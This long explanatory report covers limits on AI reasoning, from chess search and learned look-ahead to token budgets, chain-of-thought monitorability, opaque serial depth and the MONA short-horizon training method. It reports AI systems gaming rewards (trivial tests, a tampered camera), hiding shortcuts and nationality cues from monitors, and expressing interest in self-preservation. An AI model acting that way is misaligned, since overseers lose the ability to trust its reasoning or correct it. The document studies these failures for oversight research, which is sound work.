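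On the 9×9 board, with each tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position. At that rate, a program that examines 64 positions per move could give up search entirely if its developer trained it with about 34 times the compute. Training is done once, whereas search is repeated at every move, so a strict cap on search would give developers a strong reason to train longer.

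Hex has simple rules, and these boards are small. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found a similar link between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports the first of Jones's results, but it doesn't show that training and search trade off at the same rate in other games.

A cap on the number of positions also does not limit how much calculation the network does on each one. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that AlphaZero might have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger, if the pattern from small games holds for chess. Such a network would do far more arithmetic per position without exceeding the cap.

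### How search gets into the weights

Distillation means training one system to reproduce the output of another, usually slower, system. AlphaGo Zero distils its own search. At each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and records π, the share that went to each possible move. Training then adjusts the network's own probabilities, p, to reduce

−Σ π(a) ln p(a),

which is smallest when p equals π. (Another term trains the network to predict the winner.)

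Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5 percent, but the search finds that the move is strong and spends 60 percent of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability towards 60 percent. In similar positions, the network will favour such moves before any search begins, which gives the next search a better starting point. DeepMind (2017) described the program as its own teacher. The larger version repeated this cycle for 40 days and 29 million games, so its network's first choice reflects a great deal of earlier search.

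Ruoss and colleagues distilled the search of a different program, Stockfish. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the evaluations. The transformer plays by estimating the value of each legal move and picking the move with the highest estimate.

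The largest version reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. It cannot have done this by remembering specific positions, because only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions occurred in training. Thompson's table listed every position, but this network has only 270 million adjustable weights, or one for every 57 evaluations, so it has to generalise.

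The transformer does not fully match Stockfish, which was rated 412 points higher in the tournament with the same 50 milliseconds per move. Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer's rating was only 2,299, possibly because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more often than people do. It also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and make no progress, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the transformer's top moves in such positions.

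The stored result of a search can even replace a very deep search. In a fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break, but a program may have to search many moves ahead before it finds that the stronger side is making no progress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position in which a Leela network, without search, finds the only move that reaches a fortress and evaluates the game as a draw.

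A search cap of zero plies would permit all of these networks, though they may still calculate a lot. Monroe and colleagues estimate that the 270-million-weight transformer uses 427 billion arithmetic operations per move.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network without explicit search might still work through future moves internally. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, each of which can build on the results of the one before. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. Networks with 2 layers solved 54.7 percent of a set of puzzles, those with 4 solved 40.5 percent, those with 8 solved 79.5 percent, and those with 16 solved 81.3 percent. Using 32 layers brought no further gain. These results fit the idea that the network needs a certain number of steps in sequence, but they don't reveal what the steps are.

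In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for these steps in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and keeps separate internal information for each of the 64 squares. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

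They first tested this by changing the network's internal activity. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for instance by adding or removing a piece, in which the network preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced its activity on one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the square where the player's second move would land lowered the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 percent. Among the squares not directly involved in either of the player's moves or in the alteration, even the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 percent.

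Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component of the network, that carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. One number controls the strength of this connection in a given position. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 percent. The network calculates about 1.5 million such numbers for each position.

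Lastly, they trained a probe, a small separate program that tries to read information from the network's internal activity. It identified where the player's second move would land in 92 percent of puzzles. The same kind of probe succeeded in only 15 percent when trained on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not simply computing the answer itself.

This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult puzzles with one clear solution, but it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The experiments also followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended them and found signs that the network holds information about moves up to seven plies ahead, though the signal for the seventh was weak. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares involved in one often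 made the network switch to the other, which suggests it keeps track of both. The effects depended heavily on the type of position.

Seven plies is slightly further ahead than practised four-in-a-row players are estimated to plan. The comparison is loose, but a program with a nominal planning depth of zero may use information about moves as far ahead as people plan.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

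Finding look-ahead inside a network doesn't make its moves predictable. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would play if its processing stopped after each layer. Its rating reached about 1,000 by the sixth layer, rose only to 1,117 by the twelfth, and then jumped to 2,268 over the last three. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but a later layer replaced it with a worse one.

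Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Most involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network's final choice was a quiet move. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found that the look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles. The later layers seemed to favor safe moves. To test whether this explained the failures, the researchers altered the network's internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved, so favoring safe moves sometimes helps.

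Anyone who had found the look-ahead in this network and assumed that it determined the move would have predicted the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle. A one-ply search could usually have corrected the network's mistake by comparing the positions after each move, because in 97 percent of these puzzles the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. A cap that forbids search can therefore leave a program with errors that very little search would fix, including missed checkmates that would baffle a supervisor.

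### What people can read in a chess network

If a cap leaves most of the computation inside the network, people need ways to inspect that computation. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated patterns. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained a second set of components to reproduce what each layer of a newer Leela network does. Only a few of these components, called features, are active at a time, which makes each more likely to stand for a single pattern. Three chess players rated how consistent the patterns were on a scale from 1 to 5. Features averaged 4.15 or 3.73, depending on the kind of feature, while ordinary neurons averaged 2.05.

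The method helped explain a surprising error. White could mate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and ranked another capture higher. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to a feature that detects one of White's pawns, although that pawn played no part in the mate. Switching the feature off raised the mating move's probability to 90.6 percent. The pawn had apparently made the network give too much weight to defence, much as in the forgotten puzzles.

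Other features are harder to describe accurately. One feature marks squares from which the opponent's queen threatens mate. This description was correct 67 percent of the time when the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10 percent of the cases that fitted the description. Some features had no clear meaning, and language models could not reliably interpret them. The explanations also differ from move to move. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two highest-rated moves and found an average overlap of 7 percent. A supervisor who understood why the network rated one move highly would therefore need an almost entirely new explanation for the next.

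Monroe and colleagues designed their Chessformer networks, which include Maia-3 and the new Leela network, to be easier to inspect. Attention, the process that moves information between squares in these networks, has two parts that people can examine separately. One mostly reflects geometry, such as which squares a rook could reach, and the other mostly reflects what is happening in the position. Many of the features they extracted from Maia-3 matched familiar ideas such as forks and pins, and were often active on the squares involved. They call these results preliminary, and recognising a fork inside a network explains far less than a whole strategy.

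Maia-3 also takes a player's rating as an input, so researchers can change its level of play without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this rating from 700 to 2500 and switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn. The average depth at which a move's computation takes place is

Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect,

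where the effect is how much switching off a head changes the network's score for that move. For forks by a knight, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper over the range of ratings, and for forks by other pieces it moved about half a layer. It increased at every one of the 18 steps.

The network has the same number of layers and does the same amount of arithmetic at every rating, so a limit on run-time computation would apply equally to the weak and strong settings. Litman's measure doesn't show how far ahead the network looks, because even blunders and quiet moves shifted deeper in the network, and mates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts. No method yet measures a network's planning depth reliably enough for a regulator or supervisor to compare it with a person's.

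### What a cap would have to cover

If only search is limited, developers can still train a network for longer, or train it on the output of a system that searches without limit. A limit on training would also have to count the computation used to produce the training data. Counting only the work of adjusting the transformer's weights would leave out the 24 years of processor time used to produce Stockfish's evaluations. The new Leela network likewise learned from games in which an earlier version had examined 600 positions per move.

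Removing search and reducing training weaken a program in different ways. Without search, a program cannot correct its network's mistakes in unusual positions, such as those that call for a sacrifice. Less training makes the network worse in all positions, so it also guides any remaining search less well. In Hex, cutting training compute to a tenth lowers a program's rating by about 500 Elo points, which gives it an expected score of about 0.05 against the original program.

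A limit on stored knowledge could cap the network's size. The smallest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained had a thirtieth of the weights of the largest and was rated 274 points lower, which gives it an expected score of 0.17 per game against the largest. That is a fairly small loss for such a large reduction, but the smallest network still has nine million weights, far too many for a person to read. The limit could instead allow only knowledge learned from human games. Silver and colleagues trained a network this way and found that it predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the human-trained program within its first day of training.

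These losses come from different games and programs, so they can't show which limit would weaken a program least. If only one limit applies, developers can partly make up for it elsewhere, as Jones did by exchanging search for training. Limiting search, training and stored knowledge together would prevent this, but the program would lose strength from all three limits. With less search, it might also be harder to inspect in one respect, because a search produces lines of play that a person can follow and question, while a network gives only its choice of move.

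## What happens when language models reason less

A language model that answers without a chain of thought is much like a chess network that plays without search. Both must rely on what the network can work out internally, which in chess can include looking several moves ahead.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model produces each token with a forward pass, which runs the text so far through all the model's layers once. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning budget limits how many tokens a model may write in its chain of thought before it answers. The budget doesn't limit the computation inside each forward pass, which people can read only partly and with special tools.

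Written reasoning makes longer calculations possible because each token can build on the ones before it. In a model with 60 layers, a calculation can pass through only 60 layers in sequence before the model writes a token. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises this to about 60,000 layers. Limiting the reasoning to 100 tokens reduces it to about 6,000.

### Enforcing a budget

The simplest way to limit a model's reasoning is to interrupt it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then used a technique they call budget forcing to control how long it reasoned. When the model reaches its limit, the surrounding program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answers. If the model is about to stop too early, the program adds "Wait" and the model continues reasoning.

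Making the model continue raised its score on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition, from 50 to 57 percent. That is a gain of only about two problems. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents budget forcing as an early sign that developers can improve models by shifting computation from training to search, the reverse of the exchange that Jones measured in Hex.

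Developers can also train a model to keep to a length stated in its instructions. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and for keeping to the requested length. A simple reward of this kind is

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |tokens requested − tokens written|,

where α sets how much length matters. If α is 0.0005, for example, a correct answer that runs 1,000 tokens over the limit earns only half the full reward.

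This training controlled length better than the s1 method and let users trade accuracy against computation smoothly. It also made short reasoning more effective. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, when both reasoned at equal length. The South Korean company Naver later used the same approach. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps that taught a model to hit budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens exactly, followed by about 100 steps that taught it to use fewer tokens where it could.

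With forced stopping, the surrounding program enforces a firm limit whatever the model does, but it may cut off a calculation halfway. Training only makes the model likely to keep to the limit, and it might teach the model to do more of its work without writing it down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that deliberately trained a model to carry out several steps of its written reasoning in a single forward pass.

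### Answers with no written reasoning

The strictest limit on reasoning is to allow none. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks, telling it to answer immediately, and compared the results with those of the earlier GPT-5.5. The table shows the share of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
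|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers worded the instructions differently for Astra and gave it each question once instead of eight times. But the differences are large, and Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets.

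The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon without written reasoning was about 3 minutes. Astra's was hard to estimate, because it got almost everything right on ten of the sets and the collection had few long tasks. Fitting a curve to the raw results gave 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten hypothetical sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, which depends partly on that assumption.

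The fitted curve has the form

share correct = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a),

where t is the time that people take, h is the time horizon and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 18.7 minutes and a = 0.55, Astra would get 80 percent of tasks right only if they took people about 1.5 minutes. The curve falls slowly, so there is no clear length of task beyond which the model needs to write.

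A separate estimate covers mathematics. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was at most 6 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who estimated Astra's time horizon had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

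With a budget of zero tokens, such a model could therefore still do more than most people can do in their heads, since few people could solve a 40-minute competition problem without paper. But the budget would rule out work far beyond these time horizons. The AI agents that together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, did the equivalent of about a century of continuous work.

Models also recall fewer facts without written reasoning. Dickson (2026), in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*, reports on a study by researchers at Google and the Technion. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts in the test, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall about a third. When they reasoned for longer, they recalled up to 65 percent of the facts they could not recall directly.

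Another Astra experiment shows that a token budget limits computation only loosely. When the researchers padded the question with the numbers 1 to 500, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, although the model still wrote no reasoning. The network processes every token of the question, so the filler gave it more places to calculate. On a test of strategic choices, a short filler lowered its score by 14 points. A supervisor who checked the length of the chain of thought would have missed both effects.

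### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant passages containing statements about probability or pieces of computer code. It is then asked how many fruits there are, and the answer is always two.

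Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. First, they requested a certain amount of reasoning, from none to several thousand tokens. Second, they had each model answer every question five times without specifying a length, and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

| Task | What went wrong with longer reasoning | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects among irrelevant numbers or code | The model returned to the distractions | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with numbers and about 80% with code |
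| The same, made to look like a famous paradox | The model treated a trivial question as a hard one | OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractions hid the resemblance |
| Estimating students' grades | The model moved from sensible assumptions to misleading clues | A few worked examples largely corrected this |
| Logic puzzles with many connected clues | The model lost its focus | All models did worse in their longer attempts |
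| Questions about self-preservation | The answers became more concerning | Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival |

The written reasoning helps to explain the counting errors. Models often got distracted by irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They seemed to try to use everything in the question, which works well when all of it is relevant but led to wrong answers here.

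Gema and colleagues looked for tasks that would produce this effect, so the results don't show how common it is. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Newer models have since surpassed all of those in the study.

A cap also might not have prevented the errors. In the logic puzzles, several models improved when Gema and colleagues requested more reasoning, but when the models chose the length themselves, their longest attempts were the worst. A model may write more because it is already stuck, and stopping it early would then save time but not produce the right answer. The evidence that a cap would help is better for Claude Opus 4 on the counting task, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

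Any fixed budget will be too large or too small for some questions. A budget that keeps a model from overthinking a question about counting two pieces of fruit may be far too small for a competition problem. The chess program Allie avoided a similar problem by searching longer in positions where people think longer. A language model could adjust its budget in the same way if it could tell which questions are hard, but the counting task suggests that models sometimes misjudge how hard a question is.

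### What supervisors can learn from shorter reasoning

Supervisors can also use a model's chain of thought as evidence of what it is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and institutes argued that written reasoning gives supervisors a rare chance to notice that a model intends to misbehave before it acts. They also warned that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour, and that developers could easily lose the ability to do it.

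Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two parts of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They had a language model score both, checked the scores on reasoning they had deliberately damaged, and found that several leading models at the time scored well.

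A smaller token budget may make a model's written reasoning easier to read but less complete. Suppose a model plans the staffing of a hospital. With 5,000 tokens, it might compare every ward and explain why it moved two nurses from one to another. With 50, it might only state the move and give one reason. A supervisor can't reconstruct the decision from the short version. If the model still compared the wards in its internal computation, the smaller budget only hid the comparison from the supervisor.

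But a model that writes less reasoning is not always harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts a whole block of text at once and then refines it, instead of writing one token after another. It wrote less reasoning than Google's ordinary Gemma model on every monitorability test, yet observers could predict its behaviour about as well. This may be partly because its reasoning in these tests ran over many blocks, which it wrote in sequence, as an ordinary model writes tokens.

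A model can also become harder to monitor without writing less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is much less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Still, the comparison across lengths suggests that requiring a minimum amount of written reasoning would not be enough to keep a model readable. A supervisor also can't assume that a model's answer depends on everything it writes. When Chen and colleagues deleted the deeper parts of the analysis written by models playing four-in-a-row, the models mostly kept their choice.

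### Opaque serial depth

Supervisors might care less about how much a model reasons in total than about how much it can reason without writing anything they can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. It treats a model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through readable text. The shortest possible circuit is very hard to find, so the paper calculates upper limits on the depth.

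A small network shows how the count works. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Now take a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each result, which takes 2 steps.
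- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The depth is therefore 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model's limit is

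11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

Limiting opaque depth differs from limiting total thought, because whenever an ordinary model writes a token, it puts its intermediate result into readable text and the count of opaque steps starts again. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a whole chain of thought has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass at full length. This remains true if the model writes itself summaries or exchanges written messages with other models.

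Some experimental models use latent reasoning, which feeds the model's internal state back into the network without turning it into words, so unread steps accumulate. Others are looped, which means they run the same layers several times before writing a token. The table applies the Gemma 3 formula to the ordinary model and to three imaginary variations of it.

| How the model reasons | Longest chain without readable text |
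|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens | About 11,500 steps |
| Writes 100,000 tokens | About 11,700 steps |
| Runs all its layers four times for each token, for 1,000 tokens | About 46,000 steps |
| Takes 1,000 latent steps and writes none of them down | About 11.5 million steps |
| Keeps unreadable notes from one conversation to the next | No fixed limit |

Cutting an ordinary model's budget from 100,000 tokens to 1,000 removes 99 percent of its written reasoning but only about 1 percent of its opaque serial depth. A limit on opaque serial depth would instead allow any amount of reasoning as long as the model wrote it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems with high serial depth and low opaque serial depth, so they are not proposing to limit machines to a human amount of reasoning.

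At 250 words a minute, a person would need about five hours to read 100,000 tokens. A token budget reduces how much they have to read, and a limit on opaque depth shortens the stretches of computation between pieces of readable text. Smaller models have an advantage here because they have fewer layers, which makes those stretches shorter. If a small model and a large one can both do a task, the small one may have to write down more of its reasoning.

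Theory gives some reason to think that low opaque depth restricts hidden planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain planning problems that an ordinary step-by-step computation solves efficiently. A model of limited depth should therefore struggle to plan much in one forward pass. But the result applies to problems that grow without limit, so we can't use it to work out how many moves ahead a particular model can look.

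Developers can calculate opaque depth from a model's design before they train it, so a limit on depth is more practical as a rule than a test of the finished model. Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with an opaque depth above 17,000 steps, though they count operations slightly differently. They also found that depth had grown slowly for years because developers had mostly made models reason for longer instead. GPT-6 Astra may be an exception. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that this was still two or three times the depth of OpenAI's other recent models. They also think it plausible that the increase helped make Astra harder to monitor, but they say the cause is unclear.

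This limit, like any other single limit, leaves gaps. It doesn't restrict parallel computation, so a network could still compare a thousand options at once, and Astra could still benefit from the filler numbers. It doesn't restrict stored knowledge either. Finding one of the 4 million entries in Thompson's table takes about 22 two-way choices in a row, so the table would have a very low opaque depth, although no master could explain its moves. Sheffield and colleagues' version also counts written reasoning as readable even if later training has made it hard to understand, which they accept so that developers can calculate opaque depth in advance.

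### What training does to written reasoning

All of these proposals depend on the model continuing to write down what matters. Google discovered by accident how training can undermine this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score in training without doing the task as its designers intended. The penalty was also applied to the model's written reasoning.

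Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Words connected with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

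The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the training did not distinguish between the two. In a similar run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. But this was only one small run, and most shortcuts continued to appear in the text.

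The effect may depend on how strong the optimization pressure is. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, added a monitor that reads the chain of thought to the training reward and found that agents became more capable and better behaved while the optimization stayed light. This resembles the early, rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured.

Training can have this effect even when nobody penalises particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models in settings where they could cheat. With a KL penalty added to keep a model close to its original behaviour, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the original model would most likely have written reasoning about honest work, so keeping that reasoning added little to the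 penalty. If so, a limit on optimization can leave the written reasoning looking ordinary while the behaviour changes.

These cases matter for reasoning budgets because training a model to be brief also puts pressure on its written reasoning. Unlike Google's penalty, a reward for short text doesn't single out shortcuts, but the model still has to leave something out, and the reward doesn't favour keeping what a supervisor needs. None of these studies tested whether length penalties hide shortcuts. Until someone does, forced stopping seems safer for oversight because it needs no such training, though Aggarwal and Welleck got better results from training.

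### AISI's findings of December 2026

AISI has been tracking these changes in pre-release tests of new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Its technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

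One of these properties is that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems, but the results on the 40-minute mathematics problems cast doubt on this. Another is that models have trouble controlling what their reasoning reveals. AISI tested this by telling models to leave certain content out of their chains of thought. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only under explicit instructions to omit content, and gave no figures for how often they omit it in ordinary use.

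This gives supervisors a reason to be wary of small budgets. Like a person in a long interview, these models seem more likely to let a secret slip the more they write. A budget of a few hundred tokens would spare a supervisor most of the reading, but it would also remove the long passages where a model is most likely to reveal what it was told to leave out.

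## Training AI to plan only a short way ahead

A reasoning budget limits how much a model thinks before it acts, but it doesn't change which actions training has rewarded. Developers can also shorten the model's planning horizon by rewarding each action only for what happens soon afterwards. This is meant to give the model no reason to pursue long plans that its supervisors don't understand.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a high return. The usual return is

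r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Developers can also truncate the return, which means counting the first few rewards in full and ignoring the rest.

Suppose an AI agent runs a shop for three days, and its reward is each day's recorded takings. If it serves customers every day, it earns 3 a day. It could instead spend the first day altering the till so that, from the third day, every sale is recorded several times. It would then earn 0 on the first day, 3 on the second and 10 on the third.

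| Rewards that count | Serve customers | Alter the till first |
|---|---|---|
| All three days in full | 9 | 13 |
| All three days, with γ = 0.5 | 5.25 | 4 |
| First two days | 6 | 3 |
| First day only | 3 | 0 |

Of these four returns, the agent learns to alter the till only from the full three-day total. Discounting is less reliable than truncation, because a large enough later payoff can outweigh the discount. If the third day brought in 20, altering the till would be worth 6.5 even with γ = 0.5.

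Capping how far ahead an agent can plan would not have the same effect as shortening its training horizon, because an agent trained on three-day totals could alter the till from habit, without looking ahead. But a short training horizon also discourages honest investment. An agent that spent the first day ordering stock for a festival might earn the same 0, 3 and 10 over the three days, and a one-day horizon would teach it not to order the stock.

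### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the honest investment and lose the trick. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. In situation s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model, and makes the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. No later reward counts towards the estimate.

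In the shop, the overseer expects ordinary service to bring in 6 over the last two days, so serving customers scores 3 + 6 = 9. She understands why festival stock will sell and expects it to bring in 13, so ordering it scores 13. She sees no reason why altering the till would help the shop, so she expects the usual 6, and the action scores 6. The agent therefore learns to order the stock and leave the till alone, even if she doesn't know that altering the till is a trick.

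Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Developers usually deal with it by changing the reward, which works only if somebody notices the bad behaviour. In a blog post about the paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Much research on oversight tries to widen the spotlight, whereas MONA gives the agent no incentive to leave it.

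MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, where no single step is enough to hack the reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, because they are not part of what the agent maximises. The agent still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same rewards for each step but also counted later rewards towards earlier steps. Two of the tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that is now several generations old.

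In the first task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests and a larger one for passing them. It earned nothing for covering a good range of cases. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make the tests trivial. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

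In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses did so 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

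The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but warned that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had very little left. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities made no difference.

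In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention it. A model can therefore learn to hide its reasoning even when nobody penalises it for stating that reasoning.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, where an agent should push only one into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and score twice. Because the task is simple, the researchers could vary the horizon from 1 step to 50. With accurate approval, short horizons produced the intended behaviour, while long ones led the agent to learn to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some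 horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons stayed safe. This suggests setting the horizon to fewer steps than the simplest harmful trick takes, but designers of a real system would not know that number. In another run, the agent always cheated at the start, and training with MONA made it stop. MONA can therefore remove a trick that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

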